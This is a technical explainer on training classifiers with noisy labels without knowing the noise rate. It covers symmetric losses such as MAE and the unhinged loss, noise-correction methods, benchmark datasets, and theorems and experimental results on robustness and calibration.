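# Noise-robust loss functions that do not need the noise rate: symmetric losses, generalised cross-entropy and peer loss

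## Wrong labels, risk, and what it means for a loss to be robust

A noise-robust loss function is a training objective that still leads to a good classifier when some training labels are wrong. Many methods for handling wrong labels first estimate how often labels are wrong and then correct the training for it. The losses covered here are designed to work without that estimate.

### Scores, losses and risk

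A classifier assigns one of k classes to an input, such as an image. A neural network does this by computing one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing the result by the sum of the exponentials. The network predicts the class with the largest probability. p_y denotes the probability the model gives to the label y.

A loss measures how badly a prediction fits a label. People ultimately care about the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. But minimising it is computationally infeasible even for linear classifiers, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere, as Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021) explain in *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*. Practitioners therefore minimise a smoother loss instead. The standard choice is cross-entropy (CE), which is minus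 the logarithm of p_y, the probability the model gives the label. CE is 0.105 when p_y is 0.9 and 3.0 when p_y is 0.05.

Risk is the expected loss over the whole population of inputs and labels, from which the training set is a sample. When some labels are wrong, a classifier f has two risks. The clean risk R(f) is its expected loss under the true labels, and the noisy risk R_noisy(f) is its expected loss under the recorded labels. The goal is a small clean risk, but training can directly reduce only the noisy risk.

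A small example shows how the two can disagree. Suppose there are three classes, and the recorded label is right with probability 0.7 and takes each of the two wrong values with probability 0.15. For a picture of a cat, model A assigns probability 0.9 to cat and 0.05 to each other class, while model B assigns 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. A has the lower loss on the true label, 0.105 compared with 0.357 for B, but B has the lower average loss over the recorded labels, 0.82 compared with 0.97 for A. No prediction has a lower average loss than B, because expected CE is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the label frequencies. Training on the noisy labels therefore moves the model away from A and towards B, although both still predict cat.

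### Where wrong labels come from

Having experts label millions of examples costs too much, so people use cheaper labels. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) names two popular substitutes. One is crowdsourcing, which pays non-experts for small labelling jobs. The other, common for images, is to enter a keyword into a search engine and use it as the label for the results. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) adds weak supervision, in which experts write labelling rules and a program applies them. Experts also make mistakes when they label by hand.

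Language models now do some of the labelling. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), for instance, includes a set of training labels from a commercial language model that judged whether each answer was coherent with the supplied text. Researchers have studied the errors of such models less than those of human annotators, and *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) describes research on learning from labels generated by language models as lagging.

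*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) distinguishes label noise from poisoning attacks by how examples are selected for corruption. In a poisoning attack, an adversary with a budget chooses which examples to alter. Under label noise, a random process determines which examples are open to corruption as the data are generated.

### Three models of label noise

The usual theory treats a wrong label as a random flip of the true one. Noise models differ in what the flip probability depends on. Each row in the tables below gives the probabilities of the recorded label. The numbers are invented.

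Uniform noise flips every label with the same probability eta, and spreads the flips evenly, so that each wrong class gets eta/(k − 1). With three classes and eta = 0.3:

| True class | Recorded "cat" | Recorded "dog" | Recorded "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Dog | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Truck | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

Class-conditional noise lets the probabilities vary with the true class, but every cat picture runs the same risk as every other cat picture:

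| True class | Recorded "cat" | Recorded "dog" | Recorded "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Dog | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Truck | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

This kind of table is called a transition matrix. With two classes, +1 and −1, two numbers determine it: e+, the probability that a true +1 is labelled −1, and e−, the probability that a true −1 is labelled +1.

Input-dependent noise gives each example its own row, so no single matrix describes the data:

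| Image | Recorded "cat" | Recorded "dog" | Recorded "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, sharp photograph | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Cat, blurred photograph | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Truck, sharp photograph | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Input-dependent noise is the most realistic of the three, since some pictures are harder to label than others. Most of the theory still assumes one of the first two. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) attributes the focus on random or class-conditional flips to a poor understanding of how annotators make mistakes.

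### What correcting for the noise demands

If the flip rates are known, an exact repair exists. For two classes, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, start from any bounded loss and build a corrected one. Write L(+1) and L(−1) for the loss of a given prediction against each label. When the observed label is +1, the corrected loss is

[(1 − e-) L(+1) − e+ L(−1)] / (1 − e+ − e-)

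and when the observed label is −1, it is

[(1 − e+) L(−1) − e- L(+1)] / (1 − e+ − e-).

An example whose true label is +1 appears as +1 with probability 1 − e+ and as −1 with probability e+. Weighting the two expressions by these probabilities and adding them cancels the L(−1) terms and multiplies L(+1) by (1 − e+)(1 − e-) − e+ e-, which equals 1 − e+ − e-. The denominator cancels this factor, leaving L(+1), the loss on the true label. So the noisy risk of the corrected loss equals the clean risk of the original one.

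For more than two classes, forward correction multiplies the model's predicted class probabilities by the transition matrix to get predicted probabilities of the recorded label, then applies CE to those. Patrini and colleagues proved that, when the matrix is invertible, this loss has the same minimiser under noisy labels as ordinary CE has under clean labels.

Even when the rates are exactly right, the repair needs more data as the noise gets heavier. Natarajan and colleagues prove a bound on the learned classifier's excess risk with a term that grows with 1/(1 − e+ − e-). That factor is 2.5 when both rates are 0.3 and 10 when both are 0.45.

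Wrong estimates of the noise rates cause a different kind of error, which more data cannot remove. If the true rates are e+ = 0.3 and e- = 0.1 but both are estimated as 0.1, the expected corrected loss for a true +1 is 0.75 L(+1) + 0.25 L(−1), which puts a quarter of the weight on the wrong label.

Good estimates of the matrix are hard to get. The method of Patrini and colleagues first trains a network on the noisy labels. For each class, it then finds the example to which the network gives that class the highest probability, and uses the network's probabilities on that example as the class's row of the matrix. This requires that each class has an unmistakable example and that the network's probabilities are accurate on that example. de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*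 that one bad probability at one point can spoil the estimate, and that neural networks often give unreliable probabilities. In the worst case, the error at a point shrinks only as n^(−a/(2a + d)), where n is the number of examples, d is the number of input dimensions and a measures how smoothly the probabilities vary. With a = 1 and d = 10, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data.

Patrini and colleagues measured the consequence on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, by flipping labels to a similar class. Each number is the test accuracy of a single training run.

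| Share of labels flipped | Plain CE | Forward correction, true matrix | Forward correction, estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63.5% | 68.1% | 64.2% |
| 60% | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

Using the estimated matrix loses most of the gain at 20% noise and all of it at 60%. At 60%, the recipe would fail even with perfect probabilities. More pictures of each class carry a neighbouring class's label than their own, so the example most likely to be labelled "otter" is not an otter, and the recipe estimates the wrong row of the matrix. CIFAR-100 is the worst case in their experiments. On the ten-class CIFAR-10, with 60% flips in the affected classes and a 32-layer network, correction with the estimated matrix reached 77.6%, against 53.6% for plain CE and 87.6% with the true matrix.

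Estimation has improved since. The method of de Juan and colleagues does not rely on probabilities at single points. For each class, it learns a rule that accepts at least a set fraction of the inputs with as few other labels among them as possible, then counts the labels in the accepted group. The error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of accepted examples, apart from a bias caused by accepting inputs from other classes. They describe their guarantees as the first finite-sample guarantees for this problem. But the method still assumes class-conditional noise, needs a separate binary problem for every class, and may struggle when some classes are rare. All such estimators also need some assumption about the clean data, since noisy labels alone do not in general determine the noise rates. There is therefore still a case for avoiding the estimate, though it is weaker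 than it was in 2016.

### What counts as robust

*Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) gives the commonly used definition of a noise-tolerant loss. For a given loss and set of classifiers, let f_clean be the classifier in the set with the lowest clean risk, and f_noisy the one with the lowest noisy risk. The loss is noise-tolerant if f_clean and f_noisy are equally likely to predict the true label on clean data.

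The definition requires f_noisy and f_clean to be equally accurate, which they can be without being the same function. Manwani and Sastry give the example of squared error with a linear classifier that separates +1 from −1 by the sign of its output. Under uniform noise, the best weights are exactly 1 − 2 eta times the clean ones. At eta = 0.3, every weight shrinks to 0.4 of its clean value, but no output changes sign, so accuracy stays the same. However, anyone who used the size of the output as a measure of confidence would be badly misled.

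Some results promise less than equal accuracy, namely that f_noisy has nearly the same clean risk as f_clean. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound of this sort for symmetric losses, those whose sum over all possible labels is constant. They let the noise rate vary from input to input, up to a maximum eta_max below (k − 1)/k, with the flips spread evenly over the wrong classes. Then

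R(f_noisy) ≤ R(f_clean) / (1 − k eta_max/(k − 1)).

With ten classes and a maximum noise rate of 0.4, the clean risk of f_noisy is at most 1.8 times the best achievable. This bound is useful if the best achievable risk is close to zero, but of little use otherwise. It also bounds only the loss, and two classifiers with similar losses can differ in accuracy.

Noise tolerance is a narrow property. A loss that yields a mediocre classifier from clean labels and an equally mediocre one from noisy labels is noise-tolerant. Tolerance also depends on the set of classifiers. If the model can represent any function, even CE is tolerant to uniform noise below (k − 1)/k, because its minimiser on noisy labels outputs the frequencies of the recorded labels, as model B did for the cat, and the true class still has the highest probability. Patrini and colleagues make the same point about high-capacity models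 with enough data, and note that for linear models even mild uniform noise can bring the result close to random guessing. A real network fits neither case, because it is usually trained on one recorded label per picture rather than the frequencies, and it has enough capacity to fit that label when it is wrong. Since trained networks differ from the minimisers in the theorems, the experiments matter as much as the theorems.

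### The test beds

Most of those experiments use the same few image collections.

| Test bed | Training images | Classes | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, synthetic flips | 50,000 | 10 | Set by the experimenter |
| CIFAR-100, synthetic flips | 50,000 | 100 | Set by the experimenter |
| CIFAR-10N | 50,000 | 10 | 9.03%, about 18% or 40.21% |
| CIFAR-100N | 50,000 | 100 | 40.20% |
| WebVision | 2.44 million | 1,000 | About 20% clearly wrong in a checked sample |

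CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and each dataset reserves 10,000 of them for testing. Experimenters corrupt only the training labels, so test accuracy measures performance on clean data. Uniform flips follow the definition above. A common recipe for class-conditional flips on CIFAR-10 relabels some trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and swaps some labels between cats and dogs. On CIFAR-100, whose classes form 20 groups of five, the flipped labels move to the next class in the same group.

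Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, replaced the synthetic flips with human mistakes. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to relabel the CIFAR training pictures. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 picture, so CIFAR-10N comes in several versions. The majority vote has 9.03% wrong labels, single workers' answers have about 18%, and the "worst" set, which takes a wrong answer wherever any of the three gave one, has 40.21%. Because the worst set deliberately selects errors, no ordinary labelling process would produce it. For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each picture, and 40.20% of the labels are wrong. The mistakes are concentrated among classes that look alike, such as trucks and automobiles. The paper also tested whether flip rates stay constant within a class, and concluded that human noise depends on the input.

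WebVision is a large dataset with uncontrolled label noise. In *WebVision Database*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) searched Google and Flickr for the 1,000 concepts of a standard ImageNet benchmark and used the search term as each picture's label. People checked the labels in the validation and test sets, which have 50,000 pictures each. In a sample of 200,000 pictures, each judged by three people, about 20% got no vote for their label and 66% got at least two. The noise rate varies widely by class, with 199 of 200 pictures passing for "tractor" and 24 of 200 for "lighter". A picture wrongly returned by a search for "lighter" may show none of the 1,000 concepts. It then has no true label to flip, so none of the three noise models strictly applies.

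## The symmetry condition

A symmetric loss sums to the same constant over all possible labels, whatever the model predicts. Under uniform noise, this property is enough to make a loss noise-tolerant, even when the noise rate is unknown. However, symmetry rules out almost every convex loss and means that the trained model's outputs are not estimates of class probabilities.

### The condition and the theorem

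With two classes, a model usually computes one score and predicts +1 when the score is positive. The loss is symmetric if its values against the two labels satisfy

L(+1) + L(−1) = K

with the same constant K for every prediction. Most two-class losses depend only on the margin z, which is the score multiplied by the label. The margin is positive when the prediction agrees with the label, and it grows with the size of the score. Flipping the label changes the sign of z, so for a loss l(z) the condition becomes l(z) + l(−z) = K.

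With k classes, the condition is

L(f(x), 1) + L(f(x), 2) + ... + L(f(x), k) = C

for every input x and every classifier f. A change in the prediction that lowers the loss on one label must therefore raise the total over the other labels by the same amount.

Manwani and Sastry proved that the zero-one loss tolerates uniform noise. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) extended the proof to every symmetric two-class loss, and Ghosh and colleagues extended it to k classes in 2017.

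The proof is short. Take any classifier f and an input x with true label y. Under uniform noise, the recorded label is y with probability 1 − eta and each of the other k − 1 labels with probability eta/(k − 1). The expected loss on the recorded label is

(1 − eta) L(f(x), y) + (eta/(k − 1)) × [the sum of L(f(x), i) over all labels i other than y].

This holds for any loss. If the loss is symmetric, the sum in brackets equals C − L(f(x), y), which gives

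(1 − eta) L(f(x), y) + (eta/(k − 1)) × [C − L(f(x), y)].

Averaging over all inputs and their true labels turns L(f(x), y) into the clean risk R(f):

R_noisy(f) = (1 − eta) R(f) + (eta/(k − 1)) × [C − R(f)].

The total coefficient of R(f) is 1 − eta − eta/(k − 1), which equals 1 − eta k/(k − 1). So

R_noisy(f) = C eta/(k − 1) + (1 − eta k/(k − 1)) R(f).

The first term is the same for every classifier, so as long as the multiplier of R(f) is positive, a classifier with lower clean risk also has lower noisy risk. The same classifier therefore minimises both. The multiplier is positive exactly when eta is below (k − 1)/k. With two classes, the formula reduces to K eta + (1 − 2 eta) R(f), and the threshold is one half.

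*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) gives an equivalent description of uniform noise that makes the threshold easier to understand. With probability p, each label is thrown away and redrawn at random from all k classes, including the right one. Then eta = p(k − 1)/k, and the multiplier is 1 − p. Below the threshold, some labels still carry information, but at the threshold p is 1, so every label is a random draw and no method could learn from them.

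The theorem makes no assumption about the distribution of the inputs or the set of classifiers. It is also stronger than the definition of noise tolerance requires, because noise leaves the ranking of all classifiers unchanged, not just the accuracy of the best one.

However, this result compares risks over the whole population. Noise multiplies the difference between any two classifiers' risks by 1 − eta k/(k − 1), making it smaller, but does not reduce the random error from a finite sample. Ghosh and colleagues therefore bound the extra error rate of a classifier learned from noisy data by the usual sampling bound divided by that factor. Their proof uses a standard result about error rates, so it covers only the zero-one loss. This analysis also assumes uniform noise; other kinds of noise need further assumptions.

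### An example with ten classes and 40% noise

Let k = 10 and eta = 0.4, and take the loss 1 − p_y, which is mean absolute error (MAE) up to a factor of 2. Over the ten labels it adds up to 10 − 1 = 9, because the ten probabilities add up to 1. With C = 9 the theorem gives

R_noisy = 0.4 + 0.556 R.

Two classifiers each assign probabilities to ten classes. The first always gives the true class 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the other nine. The second gives every class 0.1.

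| Classifier | 1 − p_y, clean | 1 − p_y, noisy | CE, clean | CE, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, 99% confident | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 2.73 |
| Uniform guess | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Under 1 − p_y, the accurate classifier has a lower risk than the uniform guess on both clean and noisy labels. Under CE, it has the lower risk on clean labels but the higher risk on noisy ones. It gives each wrong class a probability of about 0.0011, so each wrong label adds a loss of 6.8, and 40% of the labels are wrong. For these two classifiers, the order under CE reverses once the noise rate passes about 34%.

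If these were the only two classifiers available, minimising CE on noisy data would select the one that has learned nothing. A flexible model would match the label frequencies, assigning probability 0.6 to the true class and 0.044 to each other class. This lowers the noisy CE to 1.55, and the model still predicts the right class. With a symmetric loss, it makes no difference which classifiers are available.

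### Testing the common losses

For two-class losses the test is to add l(z) and l(−z) and see whether the total changes with z.

| Loss | l(z) | Total at z = 1 | Total at z = 3 | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 if z < 0, 0 if z > 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Ramp | (1 − z)/2, cut off at 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^z) | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Hinge | 1 − z, cut off at 0 | 2 | 4 | No |
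| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 1.63 | 3.10 | No |
| Squared | (1 − z)² | 4 | 20 | No |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^(2z))² | 0.79 | 0.995 | No |

The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, satisfies the symmetry condition only while z stays between −1 and 1. Its total over the two labels is 2 in that range and grows outside it. The logistic loss is CE for two classes.

For networks with a softmax output, Ghosh and colleagues did the same sum over k labels. MAE, which they write as 2 − 2p_y, totals 2k − 2 for every prediction. The total for the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the label varies, but only between k − 1 and 2k − 2. With ten classes, it is 9 for a uniform guess and 18 for a fully confident prediction. The total for CE with the same ten classes is 23 for a uniform guess and grows without limit as any class's probability goes to zero.

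They then trained networks on uniformly corrupted labels and measured accuracy on clean test data, averaging six runs. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Data | Loss | No noise | 30% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CE | 99.4% | 91.4% | 58.9% |
| MNIST | Squared error | 99.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| MNIST | MAE | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CE | 78.1% | 56.0% | 30.8% |
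| CIFAR-10 | Squared error | 80.7% | 70.3% | 52.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAE | 78.1% | 70.1% | 53.3% |

If training found the minimisers in the theorem, accuracy with MAE would not fall. It hardly falls on MNIST, but it falls by 25 points on CIFAR-10, which is much better than CE but still far from noise-tolerant. The paper suggests that the best achievable risk on such data may be large or that there may be too few examples.

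Squared error isn't symmetric, but it does about as well as MAE in this table, and the paper says this is because it is bounded. That explanation doesn't hold for all of the paper's data. On news articles in 46 categories with 60% noise, MAE reached 63.6% and squared error 40.8%, which is below CE at 46.7%.

The savage loss is a cleaner test of whether being bounded is enough, because it never exceeds 1 but is not symmetric. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) included it in its experiments for this reason. Small networks were trained on data in which 35% of the positive labels and 45% of the negative labels were wrong. On the four data sets the paper highlights, accuracy averaged over the two classes was between 81% and 95% with the sigmoid loss, and between 73% and 80% with the savage loss. The logistic loss, which is not bounded,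 did about as well as the savage loss.

A loss that isn't symmetric can still be noise-tolerant for some sets of classifiers. Manwani and Sastry showed this for squared loss with a linear classifier. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) shows that a two-class loss must be symmetric if it is to rank all classifiers, including those that choose their scores at random, the same way on noisy labels as on clean ones for every data distribution and every uniform noise rate below one half. This result leaves aside useless losses that rank classifiers without regard to the labels. The paper leaves open exactly which losses meet the weaker requirement of equal accuracy.

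### The cost in convexity

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Convex losses are convenient for linear models because every local minimum of the average loss is a global minimum, and standard methods find it reliably. The hinge, logistic and squared losses are convex, but the zero-one, ramp and sigmoid losses are not.

A symmetric loss that is never negative cannot be convex unless it is constant, and a constant loss is useless. Symmetry means that l(z) = K − l(−z). If l is convex, the right-hand side is concave, so l is both convex and concave and must be a straight line. A straight line with a nonzero slope eventually drops below zero, so l must be constant.

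The lack of symmetry in convex losses matters a great deal in the worst case. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) studies boosting, which combines simple classifiers by a weighted vote. Its result covers convex potentials, which are smooth convex losses that never increase with the margin z, slope downwards at z = 0 and approach zero as the margin grows. Examples include the logistic loss and the exponential loss used by AdaBoost, the best-known boosting method. For every convex potential and every uniform noise rate between 0 and one half, the paper constructs a data set that some linear classifier gets entirely right, but on which the classifier with the lowest noisy risk is wrong on half the examples.

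The data set needs only four examples, all with true label +1. In one numerical version, one example lies at (1, 0), two lie at (0.02, −0.02) and one lies at (0.02, 0.10). Long and Servedio call the two identical examples penalizers and the last one the puller. A classifier with weights w1 and w2 gives an input the score w1 x1 + w2 x2, with no constant term. The weights (1, 0) give all four examples a positive score.

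If each label is flipped with probability 0.1, the expected logistic loss of each example, considered alone, is lowest at a score of 2.2. To give the penalizers that score using w1 alone, w1 would have to be 110. The example at (1, 0) would then also score 110, and its loss would be 110 whenever its label was flipped. The w1 that minimises the total loss is therefore small, and only w2 can change the scores of the other three examples much. Raising w2 helps the puller more than it hurts the two penalizers, because w2 is multiplied by 0.10 in the puller's score and by −0.02 in each penalizer's.

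The minimum is at about w1 = 2.5 and w2 = 9.3. Each penalizer's score there is 0.02 × (2.5 − 9.3) = −0.14, so the classifier misclassifies both. Its average noisy loss is 0.561. The best classifier with w2 = 0 gets every example right but has a higher average noisy loss, 0.587.

Long and Servedio proved that neither stopping training early nor setting a limit in advance on the sum of the absolute weights helps. The effect also appears in less artificial conditions, though still on data they designed. With 10% of the labels flipped, three boosting methods had average training errors of 27% to 33% over 100 data sets.

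The construction depends on the restricted model as well as the loss. Adding a constant term to the classifier would solve the four-example problem, since every true label is +1. More generally, van Rooyen and colleagues prove that when the model is unrestricted, every loss whose minimiser picks the more likely class tolerates uniform noise, as CE does. Long and Servedio's intuition is that an unrestricted model can make all its predictions with equally low confidence, so no single flipped label adds a very large loss. *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023) attributes the failure to linear separators alone, not to the losses or the algorithms. That seems too strong, since a different convex loss solves the same problem with the same linear classifiers. The loss must therefore be part of the explanation.

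### The unhinged loss

Van Rooyen and colleagues call this loss, 1 − z, the unhinged loss because it is the hinge loss without the cut-off at zero. Its values for the two labels, 1 − z and 1 + z, add up to 2. By the straight-line argument, it is the only convex symmetric two-class loss, up to scaling and added constants.

Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply to the unhinged loss because this loss falls without limit as the margin grows, while a convex potential levels off at zero. For the example at (1, 0), increasing an already large score barely lowers the logistic loss when the label is right but raises it a lot when the label is flipped. With the unhinged loss, the same increase lowers the loss on each correct copy by as much as it raises the loss on each flipped one. Since correct copies are more common, an example with true margin z contributes 1 − (1 − 2 eta) z on average, which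 always falls as the margin grows.

The loss has no lower limit, so it has no minimum unless something limits the size of the weights. With a penalty on their squared length, the best weights are proportional to the average of label times input. For the four examples, this average is (0.265, 0.015) with clean labels. Uniform noise multiplies it by 1 − 2 eta, so 10% noise changes it to (0.212, 0.012), which points in the same direction. Weights in this direction classify all four examples correctly. The strength of the penalty changes only the length of the weight vector, so it doesn't need tuning for classification.

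Van Rooyen and colleagues compared the unhinged loss with the hinge loss and t-logistic loss, a non-convex loss that other researchers had proposed for noisy data. They used random samples of 800 from a version of this data set with 0.5 in place of 0.02. The numbers are average error rates on clean labels over 125 trials.

| Noise rate | Hinge | t-logistic | Unhinged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
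| 10% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 38% | 22% | 0% |
| 40% | 42% | 22% | 0% |
| 49% | 47% | 39% | 34% |

The t-logistic column shows that giving up convexity does not by itself make a loss robust. The last row shows the effect of a finite sample. At 49% noise, 1 − 2 eta is only 0.02, so the average still points in the right direction in theory, but 800 examples are too few to find that direction reliably.

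The solution scores an input by its average similarity to the positive examples minus its average similarity to the negative ones, and does not account for correlations among the features. On one of the four ordinary data sets that the paper reports, the unhinged loss had an error rate of 19% with clean labels, against 5% for the hinge loss. The hinge loss's error rate rose to 15% at 10% noise and 21% at 20% noise, while the unhinged loss stayed at 19% throughout.

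The hinge and logistic losses can also be made to behave this way. A strong enough penalty on the squared length of the weights keeps all scores near zero, where any smooth loss is almost linear. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that the solution for any twice-differentiable convex potential then approaches the unhinged solution, and that the hinge loss solution becomes identical to it. Heavy regularisation therefore makes ordinary linear methods robust to uniform noise, but also as crude as the unhinged classifier.

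In Charoenphakdee and colleagues' experiments, the unhinged loss did well with small neural networks but badly in most tests with convolutional networks, the usual type for images, when the measure was average accuracy over the two classes. They suspect this is because the loss has no lower bound. Their alternative, the barrier hinge loss, is a straight line over a wide range of margins, like the unhinged loss, but rises steeply on both sides of that range. It is convex and never negative. It is symmetric only inside the range, but the steep sides tend to keep the scores there.

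### Splitting any loss into two parts

The unhinged loss also turns up inside CE. Lemire Paquin and colleagues prove that every loss is the sum of a symmetric loss and a term that does not depend on the label, and that there is only one way to split it, up to constants. The label-blind term is the average of the loss over all k labels:

B(f(x)) = [L(f(x), 1) + ... + L(f(x), k)] / k.

The symmetric part is the remainder, L(f(x), y) − B(f(x)), which is symmetric because its values over the k labels add up to zero. The split is unique up to an additive constant. If a loss had two such splits, the difference between their symmetric parts would equal the difference between their label-blind parts, up to sign, so it would be both symmetric and label-blind. A label-blind function has the same value on all k labels, and if those k equal values always add up to the same total, the function is constant.

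Combined with the uniform-noise theorem, the split shows how noise distorts a loss that isn't symmetric. Noise multiplies the risk of the symmetric part by 1 − eta k/(k − 1) and leaves the label-blind part unchanged. In the ten-class example, the 99% confident classifier has a label-blind part of CE of 6.12 and a symmetric part of −6.11 on clean labels, for a total of 0.01. With 40% noise, the symmetric part shrinks to −3.40 and the total rises to 2.73. For the uniform guess, the symmetric part is zero and the label-blind part is 2.30, so the total is 2.30 with or without noise. The label-blind part of CE penalises confidence, and noise shrinks the symmetric part that normally offsets this penalty.

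In terms of the scores s_1 to s_k that enter the softmax, CE is −s_y + log(e^(s_1) + ... + e^(s_k)). The logarithm does not depend on the label, so it drops out, and the symmetric part of CE is

−s_y + (s_1 + ... + s_k)/k.

This is the multi-class unhinged loss. Other researchers used the same formula for different purposes before 2026. The same operation applied to the squared error of the softmax probabilities gives MAE, up to scale and a constant.

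With two classes, a loss splits into an odd part, which is symmetric, and an even part, which is label-blind. For the squared loss (1 − z)², the symmetric part is −2z, which is the unhinged loss again, and the label-blind part is 1 + z². With a linear classifier, the symmetric part is linear in the weights and the label-blind part is quadratic. Uniform noise multiplies the linear part by 1 − 2 eta, which shrinks the best weights by the same factor but keeps their direction. This is why squared loss tolerates uniform noise with linear classifiers. The label-blind part of the logistic loss is not quadratic, so noise can change the direction of the weights as well as their length.

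Lemire Paquin and colleagues also extend the uniqueness result to k classes. Up to scaling and added constants, the multi-class unhinged loss is the only convex symmetric loss that is not constant, never increases when the score of the labelled class rises, and does not change when the classes are renamed. The first half of the proof repeats the straight-line argument. For any one label, the loss equals a constant minus the losses for the other labels, so it is both convex and concave in the scores and must be linear. Because renaming the classes does not change the loss, the labelled class has one coefficient and all the others share a second. The symmetry condition then fixes the ratio between the two.

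The assumption that the loss treats all classes alike is necessary, because without it a linear loss can sum to zero over the labels and still not be the unhinged loss. An example with three classes is the loss that equals −s_1 + s_2 + s_3 for label 1, s_1 − s_2 for label 2 and −s_3 for label 3.

"Convex" here means convex in the scores. MAE is linear in the probability p_y, but p_y is a nonlinear function of the scores, and MAE is not convex in them. Some earlier papers treated MAE as the multi-class version of the unhinged loss, but the two agree only near the point where all scores are equal. Near that point, every smooth symmetric loss that meets the same assumptions and has a non-zero slope is approximately a multiple of the unhinged loss. For 1 − p_y the multiple is 1/k, so the slope at the start of training is small when there are many classes, which is one reason training with MAE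 is slow.

The symmetric part of CE turns out to be usable in deep networks. These are average test accuracies over three runs, with uniform noise:

| Data | Loss | Clean | 40% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CE | 93.5% | 69.7% | 32.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Unhinged | 93.0% | 86.2% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CE | 77.3% | 47.8% | 14.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unhinged | 74.7% | 59.9% | 21.0% |

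Lemire Paquin and colleagues rescaled each vector of scores to length 1 before applying the loss, which keeps the loss from decreasing to minus infinity. The loss remains symmetric but is no longer convex in the network's raw scores, so these results support symmetry more than convexity. They are also consistent with the suspicion that unboundedness caused the earlier failures with convolutional networks. Holding the learning rate constant until near the end of training raised the unhinged loss's accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 80% noise from 21.0% to 37.1%. The paper also combines the unhinged loss with MAE in two further losses, SGCE and alpha-MAE.

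### The right class without its probability

A loss that is always zero is symmetric, and every classifier minimises it, so symmetry alone does not lead to good classifiers. The loss must at least be classification-calibrated too, which means that a model predicts the most likely class if its output for each input is chosen separately to minimise the expected loss.

For symmetric two-class losses this is easy to check. Suppose that a given input has label +1 with probability a, and the model gives it the score s. The expected loss is a l(s) + (1 − a) l(−s). Replacing l(−s) with K − l(s) turns this into

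(2a − 1) l(s) + (1 − a) K.

The best score minimises l(s) when a is above one half and maximises it when a is below one half. By symmetry, the maximising score is the minimising score with its sign changed. Charoenphakdee and colleagues conclude that a symmetric loss is calibrated exactly when it can get lower at positive margins than at margins of zero or below. The ramp, sigmoid and unhinged losses all meet this condition.

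For a calibrated symmetric loss, the excess error rate over the best possible classifier is at most the excess risk divided by the gap between the lowest loss at non-positive margins and the lowest loss at positive ones. For the sigmoid loss this gap is one half, so the excess error rate is at most twice the excess clean risk. Under uniform noise at rate eta, the excess clean risk is the excess noisy risk divided by 1 − 2 eta. At eta = 0.3, the excess error rate for the sigmoid loss is therefore at most five times the excess noisy risk.

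The same formula shows that the best score under a symmetric loss indicates which class is more likely, but not how much more likely. The score depends only on whether a is above or below one half, so an input with a = 0.51 gets the same score as one with a = 0.99.

MAE behaves the same way with k classes. Let a_i be the probability that the label of a given input is i, and p_i the probability that the model gives to class i. The expected value of 1 − p_y is

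1 − (a_1 p_1 + ... + a_k p_k).

To minimise this, the model must put all its probability on the class with the largest a_i, since moving any of it to a less likely class raises the loss. For the earlier picture of a cat, with label probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, a model that outputs these same probabilities has an expected loss of 0.465. A model that gives cat 0.9 and the other classes 0.05 each has an expected loss of 0.355, and one that gives cat a probability of 1 has 0.30.

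In their proof that MAE is calibrated, Ghosh and colleagues give the label probabilities themselves as the unique minimiser. The calculation above shows that this is wrong, but their conclusion still holds because the most likely class gets the largest output.

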